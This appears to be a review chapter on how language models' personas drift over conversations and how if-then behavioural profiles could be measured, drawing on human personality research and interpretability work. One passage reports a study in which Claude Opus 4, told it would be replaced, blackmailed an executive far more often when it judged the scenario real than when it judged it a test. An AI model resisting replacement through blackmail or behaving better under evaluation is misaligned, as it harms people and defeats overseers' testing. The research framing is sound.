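A model's character can change during a conversation even when it has no system prompt to forget. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes. They subtracted the average activations for the fully played roles from the average for the model's default manner, which gave them a direction in the space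 of activations. A reply's position along this direction shows how closely the model's internal state resembles the default assistant's.

Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models being tested moved only slightly and stayed within their normal range when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They ended much further from the default when the user worked through emotional problems or asked about the nature of AI, whichever model played the user. In one conversation about consciousness, Qwen hedged at first but later assured the user, whose family was worried, that the user was not losing touch with reality.

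Lu and colleagues plot the size of the movement in activation units, which don't translate into points of warmth or rudeness. A separate experiment gives some idea of how position relates to behaviour. The first turn told the model to play a role, and the second contained a harmful request. The model's position after the first turn correlated at .39 to .52 with its rate of harmful answers in the second, accounting for 15 to 27% of the variance in that rate. The role also mattered, since the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon.

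The researchers also tested what moves a model along the axis. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variance in the position of the next reply, but for only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message and less on the model's previous position. The 10% figure is compatible with this conclusion because successive messages in a conversation are usually similar, so the changes in position are small and contain a lot of noise.

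The high figure is less informative than it looks, because the analysis pooled all four conversation topics. A formula that only distinguished therapy from coding would predict much of the variance, even if the model also drifted within each therapy conversation. Asking the same question at turns 1, 5 and 15 would show whether the model itself changes. Without that test, the curves may reflect users confiding more as they go on, while the model answers each message much as it would have at the start.

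### After a long coding session

Programming jobs often run longer than fifteen turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a real session with 1,242 user turns in which a Claude model worked as a coding agent. They copied the session at 12 positions and asked 23 models to set the code aside and answer a question, such as what their favourite programming language is. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how well they kept to the usual assistant manner. For example, "I don't have preferences" scored 3, while enthusiastically choosing Python scored 0.

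| Model | After filler | After the coding session | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

The drop was at least 0.30 points in 17 of the 23 models. Ding and colleagues regard the lack of a drop in Opus 4.1 as an important open question. Opus 4.1 was already stating preferences freely after filler, with a score of 0.88, so it had little room to fall, which may explain part of the result. Llama 3.3 had plenty of room to fall, but its score didn't change either.

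Ding and colleagues call this persona drift, but it is closer to carry-over as defined here. In a larger test with 57 sessions, the drop was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Most tests used a window of only about 30,000 characters, which could hide a gradual build-up, but full-length sessions gave the same pattern. Sessions from unrelated work lowered the scores about as much, while filler did not. The drop therefore depends on the kind of text rather than its length or the particular history. Summarising the earlier session to save space, which coding agents do routinely, made almost no difference (an average change of −0.03 over 169 summaries).

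The size of the effect is much less certain. In the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drop of only 0.165 points, and the averages from five judges differed in sign. Every judge, however, found larger drops in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. In tests from September 2026, the drop was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, almost zero for GPT-6, and in between for Claude Fable 5.1. In the 23-model comparison, all the models read a transcript that a Claude model had written, so their answers may partly imitate Claude's manner, and they might change less after sessions of their own.

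A reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to the usual manner. However, the reminder includes a statement that the model has no aesthetic preferences, so it is hardly surprising that the replies then repeat it.

### Earlier topics and the user's style

Carry-over can be weaker when the subject changes. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that in simulated conversations on similar topics, a behaviour shown in one turn tended to persist in later turns. When the topics were unrelated, a model's earlier internal states had much less influence on its later ones. This seems to conflict with the finding that the coding sessions affected answers to unrelated questions. The difference may arise because a general manner carries over more easily than a specific behaviour, but the two studies measured such different things that their results can't confirm this or rule it out.

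Models also carry over facts, including ones that no longer apply. *Lost with a Map* (2026) gave eight models a piece of information and later replaced it, as a customer might correct a delivery address. The researchers then hid the original mention and measured how the odds of the old value against the new one changed. Even after the correction, the original mention multiplied those odds by at least 100 in every model. The old value therefore still influenced the models' answers, though this doesn't mean they used it.

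Accommodation is harder to measure because people adapt too. If a model and its user write alike by turn 20, the similarity alone doesn't show whose style changed. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) therefore examines both whether models converge on their users' style and whether users converge on the model's. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) avoids this problem by having models write replies within existing dialogues, so the partner can't adapt in return. It found that the models' style became more like that of the text they were given.

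### Training a model to stay in character

Models usually learn a persona from example dialogues, which contain none of the model's own mistakes. In a real conversation, a small slip becomes part of the context and can lead to another. *OSPD* (2026) instead trains a model on its own conversations, which run up to 40 turns.

| Training method | Persona consistency at 10 turns | At 60 turns | Drop |
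|---|---|---|---|
| OSPD | 88.2 | 83.0 | 5.2 |
| Reinforcement learning over many turns | 86.0 | 74.0 | 12.0 |
| Training on example dialogues | 82.0 | 60.0 | 22.0 |

The methods differ by about 6 points at 10 turns and by 23 at 60 turns, so a short test would miss most of the benefit. The 60-turn result is also encouraging because those conversations are longer than the ones used in training. But a rigid character might score as well as one that adapts to each scene.

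*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a judge model to reward each line a simulated person writes. Depending on the version, the reward measures agreement with the persona description, agreement with the person's earlier lines, or consistent answers to questions. The method reduced inconsistency more than training on examples did. A drawback of rewarding agreement with earlier lines is that a character who happens to sound gloomy in the second line is rewarded for staying gloomy, even if that contradicts the description.

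*Point of Order* (2025), which simulates speakers in civic deliberations, provides weaker evidence. It measures how well turns can be attributed to the right speaker early and late in a simulation. Fine-tuning reduced the average change in this score from 0.128 to 0.080, but it helped in only 12 of 18 comparisons. A result at least that good would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

### Whether drift counts against a trait

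When a model playing Lestat starts to sound like an ordinary assistant, whether the drift counts against consistent traits depends on whether we attribute the traits to the persona or to the model's weights. It counts against the persona's traits, because the characters become harder to tell apart, but it is also evidence that the weights have a stable default manner to which the model returns.

It also matters whether the movement is regular. If a model becomes less guarded in every conversation about grief, that is a predictable response to a kind of conversation, and it can be part of a trait. If the model becomes less guarded only because it happened to pick an intimate phrase in its second reply, the movement reveals little about the model. A simple equation shows what separates the two cases. Suppose d_t is how far the reply at turn t lies from the model's usual level at that point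 in such a conversation, and

d_t = φ·d_(t−1) + e_t,

where e_t is fresh sampling noise with variance σ² and φ is the fraction of a deviation that passes to the next turn. If φ is below 1, the variance among reruns settles at

σ² / (1 − φ²).

At φ = 0.5, this is 1.33σ², and an early accident shrinks by half after one turn. At φ = 0.9, it is 5.3σ², and the same halving takes six or seven turns. At φ = 1, accidents never fade and the reruns keep spreading apart.

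The data mostly support the view that models change in regular ways during a conversation, at least on average. Therapy-like conversations moved all three of Lu's models in the same direction with all three simulated users. In Ding's study, the open model Qwen3-32B shifted in all 57 coding sessions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) links persona drift to regular end states that models reach when they talk to each other, which suggests that a conversation can return to a typical path after a chance deviation.

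But averages over many conversations cancel out the accidents that φ describes, so they can't show how predictable a single conversation is. One of Lu's examples suggests chance can matter a good deal. A prompt had made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it answered one unethical question after another. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back to its normal range. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the reruns. To find out how far early accidents persist, a tester has to rerun whole conversations from the first turn, because rerunning only the last reply leaves the earlier accidents in place.

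## If-then profiles

An if-then profile is the part of a model's pattern of behavior across situations that other models don't share. For example, if a user writes about grief, then one model may become less guarded to a greater extent than other models do. Testers look for a profile in the model's residuals, which are the differences between its average score in each situation and the score predicted from the model and situation effects. The residuals estimate the model-by-situation interaction, but they always contain some noise, so they count as a profile only if the same pattern recurs in new data.

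### Five situations at a summer camp

In 1994, Shoda, Mischel and Wright published a test of this kind on children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp. Mischel and Shoda describe how it worked in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995).

Earlier researchers had mostly defined situations by place or activity, such as the playground or an arithmetic test. Even if a child behaves the same way in every woodworking class, that pattern is hard to apply elsewhere. Teasing, by contrast, happens in woodworking class, at lunch and on the playground. To find out which features mattered to the people at the camp, the researchers asked children and staff to describe particular children and collected the conditions they mentioned, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The two features that stood out were whether the encounter was pleasant or unpleasant and whether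 the other person was an adult or a child.

The researchers chose five situations from these. Three were unpleasant: another child teasing, provoking or threatening the child; an adult giving the child a warning; and an adult excluding the child from an activity for a while. The two pleasant ones were a friendly approach from another child and praise from an adult. Observers then followed each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks.

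The researchers scored each child's behaviour in a situation as the number of standard deviations above or below the other children's average there, which removes what is normal for the situation. They split each child's encounters into two non-overlapping samples and correlated the child's five scores in one sample with the five in the other. If children differed only in how aggressive they were in general, the remaining variation between situations would be noise and these correlations would average zero.

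| Behaviour | Average profile correlation, all five situations | Three unpleasant situations only |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 (not significant) |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 (not significant) |
| Physical aggression | Not computed | .32 |

The second column of figures is the more persuasive one. A child could get a stable profile over all five situations just by reacting more strongly than others to anything unpleasant, but that can't explain a stable pattern among three unpleasant situations. For verbal aggression and compliance, the pattern was as stable there as over all five. (The researchers could not compute a five-situation profile for physical aggression because only one child all summer became physically aggressive after an adult's praise. A study of rudeness in chatbots could easily run into the same problem.)

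One child was over two standard deviations more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult warned him, but slightly less aggressive than average when another child approached him in a friendly way. A second child was most aggressive, relative to the others, when approached in a friendly way by another child. A single aggression score would hide this difference, which would be useful for a camp counsellor to know.

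The profile correlations for these two children were .89 and .49. But with only five situations, a child with no real pattern would reach .49 by chance about one time in five. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about the group than about any one child. An average correlation of .47 is also modest, since one profile then accounts for about 22% of the variation in the next.

Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed observations of conscientiousness in 63 Carleton College students, made in places such as the classroom and the dormitory. Students who considered themselves consistent kept their rank across situations no better than the others. But their if-then profiles were stable, with an average correlation near .5, while the other students' profiles had almost no stability. When people call themselves consistent, they may be thinking of a familiar pattern in how their behaviour varies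 between situations. The finding comes from one reanalysis of old data, so it needs repeating.

### Why averages are more reliable

Mischel and Shoda compare an average across situations to a climate. It is useful to know that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would never learn to forecast the weather. The comparison is flawed because weather stations take a great many readings, and a profile needs far more observations than an average does.

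*Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* reports on 42 people who described their feelings on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions. Their average levels tended to be highly stable over time and consistent across situations, but single responses seldom were. An if-then profile falls between an overall average and a single response, because each of its points averages only the occasions in one situation.

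The difference can be calculated. Suppose a tester measures a profile twice, with r replies in each situation each time. Over many situations, the two profiles should correlate at about

σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_e² / r),

where σ_c² is the variance of the interaction and σ_e² is the variance of the noise. With the invented values used earlier for warmth (0.67 for the interaction and 2.00 for the noise), one reply per situation gives 0.25 and ten replies give 0.77. One reply from each of four tasks was enough to measure the models' average warmth with a coefficient of 0.78. In this example, then, it takes forty replies to measure a model's profile about as reliably as four replies measure its average.

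Data from everyday life show a similar pattern. Kuper, Breil and colleagues (2022), in *Individual differences in contingencies between situation characteristics and personality states*, analysed 32,052 reports from 952 people to measure contingencies, meaning how strongly a person's states rise or fall with a feature of the situation, such as how sociable it is. Differences between people in these contingencies had an average reliability of .47, whereas Fleeson's weekly averages correlated at about .9. The two studies differ in many ways, so the size of the gap is only approximate.

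The contingencies' stability over a short period was .43. This is a latent correlation, so it is already corrected for measurement error. More reports per person would measure the contingencies more reliably but would not make them last longer, so some of what looks like a personal signature one month may be gone the next.

*Individual Differences in Situational Contingencies as Personality Variables*, a project summary from Germany's main research funder, the DFG, notes that earlier work on contingencies relied almost entirely on one method at a time, often self-report. If the same person rates both the situation and their own behaviour, a bad mood can make both ratings more negative and create a contingency that an observer would not see. The camp study avoids this problem because observers recorded the children's behaviour.

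If-then profiles have to be measured because they can't be guessed from trait scores. In the 2022 study, people's contingencies were only weakly and inconsistently related to their average states and their questionnaire traits. For *Cultural Differences in the Personality Triad*, Kuper, Gardiner and colleagues asked 15,221 people, mostly students in 61 countries, to describe one situation from the previous day. Traits and situations each predicted behaviour, but knowing someone's traits did little to help predict how that person reacts to a particular kind of situation. The study could not measure anyone's profile with only one situation per person, but it suggests that a model's average warmth is a poor guide to where the model will be unusually warm or cold.

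### Two models with the same average

Models A and B both average 4 in the invented warmth scores across small talk, tutoring, negotiation and code review. The table gives the residuals of all three models and a second set from fresh runs.

| Residual warmth (invented) | Small talk | Tutoring | Negotiation | Code review | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, first runs | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | |
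| Model A, fresh runs | +1.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.95 |
| Model B, first runs | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | |
| Model B, fresh runs | +0.5 | −1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.29 |
| Model C, first runs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Model C, fresh runs | −2 | +0.5 | +1.5 | 0 | Undefined |

On the first runs, A is unusually warm in small talk and unusually cold in negotiation, and B is the reverse. A's pattern repeats on the fresh runs, with a correlation of 6/√(8 × 5) = 0.95 between the two sets. B's does not, with a correlation of −1/√(8 × 1.5) = −0.29, so only A has an if-then profile. A shop that chose B for its unusually warm first negotiation would not see that warmth repeated.

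Model C shows why the situation averages must be subtracted first. Its original scores of 8, 7, 6 and 7 follow the average of the three models exactly, so its residuals are all zero and no correlation can be calculated. Without the subtraction, someone could mistake the changes in its scores from task to task for C's signature.

Four tasks and three models are too few for a firm conclusion, even about A. If two profiles over four situations are unrelated and the noise follows a bell curve, every correlation between −1 and +1 is equally likely, so a value of 0.95 or higher turns up by chance about one time in forty. With three models, the residuals also depend heavily on each other, because those for each task must add up to zero. C's −2 in the fresh runs balances the +1.5 and +0.5 of the other two. If M models have unrelated tendencies, the residual profiles of any two correlate at −1/(M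 − 1) on average, which is −0.5 for three models and −0.04 for 25. Part of the mirror image between A and B would therefore appear in almost any study this small.

### Designing the test for models

A tester who sends the same supplier email in both rounds learns only how a model reacts to that email. To learn how it reacts to negotiation in general, the tester needs several negotiations, with different ones in each round, as the camp researchers had different episodes of teasing in their two samples. Each round should also have its own paraphrases of the prompt. If both rounds open with "You are a buyer", a model's odd reaction to that phrase will recur and look like a reaction to negotiation.

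Each email also has to be run several times because of the reliability formula. Testing ten models on twenty kinds of situation, with ten examples of each kind and four replies to each example, would produce 8,000 replies. Half the examples would go into each round. Generating the replies is a small job for a computer compared with watching one child for 167 hours. Using twenty kinds of situation instead of four also makes the result for a single model more informative, because the standard deviation of chance correlations is about 0.23 rather than 0.58.

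The tester should compute the situation averages separately in each round so that noise in one round can't affect the other. No single company's models should dominate the group, because the average would then mostly reflect those models, and subtracting it would remove their shared habits from their residuals. As a final check, the tester can compare each model's first profile with the other models' second profiles. If model A's first profile predicts model B's second profile as well as it predicts A's own, the pattern isn't specific to A.

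Subtracting the situation averages also removes any shift that a judge model's expectations add equally to every model's score. It does not correct for a judge that is lenient only towards one model's terse style.

It is harder to decide what counts as a kind of situation. Mischel and Shoda warn that if researchers define situations by features that mean nothing to the people they study, the resulting profiles will be unstable and meaningless. The camp researchers could ask the children which features mattered to them, but a model's own account may be no more accurate than its answers to a personality questionnaire. The tester may therefore have to vary the features one at a time and see which ones change the replies.

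### Candidates in existing data

In Zhao and colleagues' study of agent logs, 61 features were stable within a type of task but failed the test of consistency across tasks. If models rank in one stable order on a feature in science tasks and in a different stable order in office tasks, then at least some models change between the two types of task differently from others. Such differences could be if-then profiles. This is an inference from two test results, because Zhao and colleagues did not check whether any model's pattern across tasks recurs in new data.

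The pattern could have other explanations. A feature with an average correlation of .29 across tasks failed the test, just as a feature with a correlation of zero did. If a model did its science tasks in one harness and its office tasks in another, the difference between harnesses might also have produced the pattern.

The word "signature" has caused some confusion here. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2, seven questionnaires with a total of 157 items. Each model answered every questionnaire five times in Chinese and five times in English. The researchers then trained programs called classifiers to identify a model from its answers. When tested on a run held back from training, the classifiers identified the right model about 81 to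 83% of the time from the chosen answers alone, and about 84% of the time when the data also included which items the model had left unanswered. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. When the classifiers were trained in one language and tested in the other, their best results were 78% and 73%.

That is good evidence that models answer these questionnaires in recognisably different ways. But the profile shows how answers vary across items and traits, while an if-then profile shows how behaviour varies across situations, and filling in a questionnaire is arguably a single situation. A classifier can also succeed without any if-then pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 38% of the items without a valid answer after five attempts, and the Claude models about 3%, so counting those items would be enough to tell them apart. A steady preference for high numbers could also identify a model. Shao and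 colleagues call for tests of whether the signatures predict behaviour beyond self-report.

Their language comparison comes closer to an if-then profile. On average, the nine models left 17.2% of items unanswered in English and 9.5% in Chinese. Kimi-K2 left 34.1% and 6.5% unanswered. Adding the average effect of English to Kimi's own average gives an expected rate of about 24% in English, so its residual is +10 percentage points there and −10 in Chinese. With two situations, the residuals are always equal and opposite, so a correlation between two such profiles can only be +1 or −1. It is more useful to check whether a gap of similar size appears again. The researchers repeated the questionnaires in June 2026 with reworded instructions, so the data for a first check exist.

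*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) has the richest set of situations. It turns 161 questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into 2,576 everyday dilemmas, of which 2,357 passed human checks. In each, a user asks for advice on choosing between two courses of action, one of which expresses the trait. Twenty-five models each answered every dilemma 20 times in free text, and a judge model decided which action each answer recommended. Ten people per dilemma also chose their preferred action.

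The models share many of the patterns the study describes. All 25 tended to settle on one action even where people were evenly divided, usually recommending it in over 90% of their answers. The instructions probably contributed to this by encouraging the models to commit to one option. Taubenfeld and colleagues also suggest that models encourage people to show emotion where most people would keep their composure. In one dilemma, a manager asks whether to admit being as frightened of layoffs as the team is. Nine people in ten would hide the fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it. The evidence for this second pattern is a set of examples. If the pattern does hold for most models, it is part of the situation effect and is removed from every model's profile.

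The models also differed where people disagreed, with some leading models leaning towards expressing a trait and others towards holding it back. Taubenfeld and colleagues interpret this as a sign that different training produces distinct dispositions. However, they compared each model's average over many dilemmas, so they measured the model effect and did not examine if-then profiles.

The same data would suit a profile test well, because the answers contain little noise. Suppose a model favours the trait-expressing action in half of all dilemmas and gives its favoured answer 90% of the time in each. The total variance of its choices is 0.25 and the variance among repeated answers is 0.09, so 64% of the variance lies between dilemmas. A researcher could sort the dilemmas into kinds, such as conflicts at work and requests from relatives, split each kind evenly between two samples, and correlate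 each model's residuals across the samples. The result is hard to predict, because some of the 64% is shared by all models and some comes from the details of individual dilemmas.

None of the studies of language models discussed so far correlates if-then profiles across split samples. Kriegmair and Wulff's word ratings come closest, since each model's odd ratings recurred over five reruns, but rating a word is very different from dealing with an angry customer. Whether models have profiles like those of the children at the camp is therefore an open question, though most of the data needed to start answering it already exist.

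### When a model takes the setting for a test

A tester could include twenty kinds of situation and still miss the most important one, because all twenty may look like tests to the model. In Mischel and Shoda's theory, a situation depends partly on how the person interprets it. A child who hears a joke as an insult is in effect being teased. Similarly, two identical requests may be different situations for a model if it treats one as an evaluation and the other as real work. Shao and colleagues describe the testing task to the model in their instructions, so all their scores come from the evaluation case.

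*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., Anthropic, 2025) measured how a model's behavior can vary with whether it thinks it is being tested. Claude Opus 4 worked as an email agent at a fictional company, where it learned from messages that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked the model to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in an evaluation.

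The gap is very large, but it does not prove that the conclusion caused the behaviour, because the researchers did not assign the conclusion at random. The reasoning that led the model towards blackmail in a given run may also have made it more likely to write "this is real". The model's statement also need not match whatever inside the model drives its choice. The results cover only Claude Opus 4, so it is unclear whether the pattern is specific to that model or shared by many.

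Even so, the figures show how a test average can mislead. If the model took half of the runs for a test, its overall blackmail rate would be about 31%, which is far too low for the runs it takes to be real and too high for the others. Two models could also have the same rate in an obvious test and behave quite differently in use. To detect this, a tester can write two versions of each situation, one with the usual signs of a test, such as placeholder names and a neat choice between two options, and one with the clutter of real work. Comparing the two versions across all the situations would show how much the signs of a test change a model's behavior, and whether they affect it more than other models. The tester would still have to check that the clutter itself isn't causing the difference, for example by adding an equal amount of it to a version that openly announces a test.

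## What inside a model ties traits to situations

A model that is warm in every round of small talk and cold in every negotiation must be responding to some difference between the two. Psychologists have three main accounts of how such regular variation arises in people, and these accounts lead to different expectations about language models.

The first is the cognitive-affective system that Mischel and Shoda proposed to explain their if-then profiles. They describe personality as a network of interpretations, beliefs, feelings and goals. Features of a situation activate some of these units, which activate others and produce behaviour. One child may hear an adult's warning as an insult, feel angry and shout, while another hears it as help and calms down. People differ in how easily each unit becomes active and in how the units are linked. Each person's network stays the same across situations,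 so it can explain both their average behaviour and the variation around it.

A language model's weights could serve as this network. If they do, criticism from a user should set off the same reaction in a maths lesson as in a dispute over a parcel. Two models with the same average warmth could also react to criticism in opposite ways.

The second account is trait activation, which Tett and Burnett (2003) developed in *A personality trait-based interactionist model of job performance*. A situation activates a trait if it offers cues that people respond to differently depending on how much of the trait they have. A crying customer offers cues for warmth, but a request to sort a spreadsheet offers hardly any. Models should therefore differ in warmth mainly in situations that offer such cues.

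The third account, situational strength, applies to all traits at once. A situation is strong if rules and cues make the expected behaviour clear, so everyone behaves in much the same way. A system prompt that dictates the wording of every refund email is a strong situation, so a warm model and a cold one should be hard to tell apart under it.

Judge and Zapata (2015), in *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*, tested the second and third accounts on published correlations between personality and job performance. All five traits predicted performance better in jobs that left people free to decide how to do the work. Extraversion predicted performance better in jobs that required social skills, and agreeableness was less of an advantage in competitive jobs. The results fit both accounts, but job performance is only an indirect measure of how strongly people express a trait.

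Trait activation and situational strength are both compatible with a single internal tendency. Let θ_m be how much warmer model m tends to be than the average model, and let λ_s be how far situation s lets that tendency show. Without noise, the model's warmth is

x_ms = μ + b_s + λ_s·θ_m.

A strong situation has a low λ_s for every trait, whereas trait activation gives each trait its own λ_s. Subtracting the averages for the model and the situation leaves the interaction

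c_ms = (λ_s − λ̄)·θ_m,

where λ̄ is the mean of λ_s over the situations. A single tendency can therefore produce if-then profiles, but they all have the same shape. A very warm model has a larger version of a slightly warm model's profile, and a cold model has its mirror image. Two models with the same average must have the same profile (unless λ̄ is zero). In the invented warmth scores, models A and B had the same average but opposite profiles in the first runs. If both profiles had recurred, one tendency could not have explained them, while a network like Mischel and Shoda's could.

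### Persona vectors

Looking inside the model might settle the matter more directly. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the method needs only a verbal description of the trait to find its vector automatically. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies it to 53 traits. The tester prompts a model to show the trait in some replies and not in others, then computes

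v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it.

A new reply's trait score is h·v / |v|, the projection of its mean activation h onto the trait vector v. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses projections of this kind to score the Big Five. Adding the vector to the activations while the model writes pushes it towards the trait, and subtracting the vector suppresses the trait.

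Such a score avoids questionnaires but usually still depends on a judge. Lu and colleagues, who mapped the assistant axis, also built vectors from a list of 240 traits. A judge rated how strongly each reply showed the trait, and the researchers kept only the traits for which the prompts made a large difference.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) checked persona vectors against system prompts written at five levels of each trait, with five prompts per level. The scores rose roughly linearly with the level. This is good evidence that the vectors track the trait level a prompt specifies, but weaker evidence that they measure, for example, how warm a model is without instructions to be warm.

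A persona vector also can't show that the model has one tendency, because it is an average over many questions. Suppose a model represents warmth differently in each of 25 situations, by 25 directions of equal length at right angles to one another. The cosine between their average and each of them is

1/√25 = 0.2,

so the score would still rise with warmth in all 25 situations. A better test is to compute a separate vector for each situation and compare them. Their cosines would be close to 1 if the model used one direction everywhere, and close to 0 in this example.

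### Amplifying one feature at a time

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for units smaller than a direction of averaged activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, with only a few active at once. Because so few are active, a single feature often responds to something a person can name, such as expressions of empathy.

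The researchers began with 100 kinds of everyday situations. A large Qwen model proposed which traits each could reveal, and three experts checked its choices. The Qwen model then wrote pairs of reactions that began with the same words. After a friend's break-up, for example, an agreeable person offers warm support and a disagreeable one focuses on practical realities. Using 500 pairs per Big Five trait, the researchers searched DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B for features that were active much more often in one kind of reaction than in the other.

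A feature can respond to a trait without influencing it. One candidate was active in 88% of the conscientious reactions and 10% of the careless ones, but amplifying it hardly changed the model's answers. The researchers therefore amplified and suppressed every candidate while the model answered six questions about how it would behave. To pass, a feature only had to clearly shift the answer to one of the six. In a check of 723 candidates, psychologists accepted 138 and the judge model accepted 286. Both accepted 103, so the psychologists rejected most of the judge model's choices.

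Zhang and colleagues kept one feature per trait for the later tests. They first had the Qwen model paraphrase all the reactions. The agreeableness feature was active in 157 more high-agreeableness reactions than low-agreeableness ones before paraphrasing, and in 160 more afterwards. The neuroticism and openness features apparently depend partly on wording, since the difference fell from 274 to 151 for neuroticism and from 132 to 95 for openness, not far above the minimum of 80.

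Oddly, the conscientiousness feature peaks almost entirely on full stops. The researchers think, plausibly, that it reflects the meaning of the whole preceding clause. It can't simply be detecting punctuation, since it was active in only 31 of the 500 careless reactions, which also end in full stops.

Next, the researchers suppressed or amplified each feature while the model gave advice in scenarios from the TRAIT benchmark. The trait score is the share of valid answers in which the model chose a high-trait option.

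| Trait | Score, suppressed | Score, unsteered | Score, amplified | Valid answers, suppressed / amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 62.8% | 70.5% | 78.5% | 99.4% / 94.2% |
| Conscientiousness | 82.9% | 87.0% | 90.4% | 98.5% / 96.1% |
| Extraversion | 39.7% | 44.6% | 66.1% | 97.2% / 98.5% |
| Neuroticism | 10.2% | 21.2% | 44.1% | 94.4% / 96.1% |
| Openness | 51.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% | 94.7% / 95.1% |

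The interventions did little damage compared with the unsteered baseline, where 96 to 98% of answers were valid. Adding a vector of averaged activations, built much like a persona vector, was riskier. For neuroticism, only 14% of answers were valid when steering in one direction and 28% in the other, and in one example the model repeated the same sentence more than 20 times. However, the researchers tried this method at only one strength, and a lower one might have worked better.

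The neuroticism and extraversion features clearly influence the model's advice. The openness result could be due to chance, since TRAIT's sampling error is about 1.6 points. A persona prompt changed openness much more, from 40.3% to 61.6%, so the model's openness can change in ways that barely involve this feature.

The scores also do not show that a feature acts in every situation. The rise in neuroticism from 21% to 44% could mean that an anxious answer became 23 points more likely in every scenario, or that the answer flipped in about a quarter of the scenarios and stayed the same in the rest. Comparing answers across TRAIT's five scenarios per tendency could distinguish these cases.

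### Gains and losses in social tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the model with the same five features on SocialEval, a benchmark of interpersonal abilities. The table gives the share of correct answers for some of these abilities.

| Feature | Ability | Suppressed | Unsteered | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Anger management | 29% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeableness | Decision-making | 49% | 47% | 42% |
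| Conscientiousness | Responsibility | 45% | 57% | 62% |
| Extraversion | Expressive skill | 41% | 45% | 52% |
| Extraversion | Goal regulation | 45% | 39% | 29% |
| Neuroticism | Creative skill | 48% | 63% | 72% |
| Neuroticism | Trust | 63% | 61% | 46% |
| Openness | Adaptability | 49% | 61% | 63% |
| Openness | Rule-following | 58% | 56% | 49% |

The researchers see the same trade-offs as those found in research on people. Extraverts, for instance, tend to be more expressive but less suited to work that needs long, solitary concentration. The mix of gains and losses makes it unlikely that steering simply damaged the model. The match with human psychology is less certain, because the paper's tables list selected abilities and some were tested with very few questions. The agreeableness scores for organisational skill, 64%, 55% and 45%, correspond to 7, 6 and 5 correct answers out of 11.

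The tables may also contain an error. The extraversion and neuroticism features have identical scores to four decimal places for energy regulation, impulse regulation, conversation and persuasion, both when the features are amplified and when they are suppressed. Two features in different layers are very unlikely to produce this, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

These results all come from one model with eight billion parameters. Steering also sets a feature to a strength the researchers choose, so it can show that the feature can change behaviour but not that it normally does. To show that it normally does, they would have to record the feature's strength during ordinary replies and check whether it predicts how warm or anxious those replies are in each kind of situation.

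### Neurons that change with the topic

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Static Personas* that the neurons behind a model's personality change from one situation to another in a consistent way, as Mischel and Shoda's theory would suggest. A neuron here is a single unit in one of the model's layers, and it counts as active when its value is above zero.

The researchers sorted questions into 30 topics, such as work, sport and relationships. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B answered each question twice, once when prompted to show a high level of a trait and once when prompted to show a low level. A neuron counted as a persona neuron for a topic if the share of the output in which it was active differed by at least 10 percentage points between the two prompts.

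On a plot of these neurons' activity, the greatest distance between two topics within one trait was about as large as the distance between traits. But 30 topics form 435 pairs and five traits form only 10, so there are many more chances to find a large distance between topics. The plot also uses the neurons' raw activity, which partly reflects the subject of the reply. Neurons below the 10-point threshold count as zero, so a tiny change near the threshold can add to the distance.

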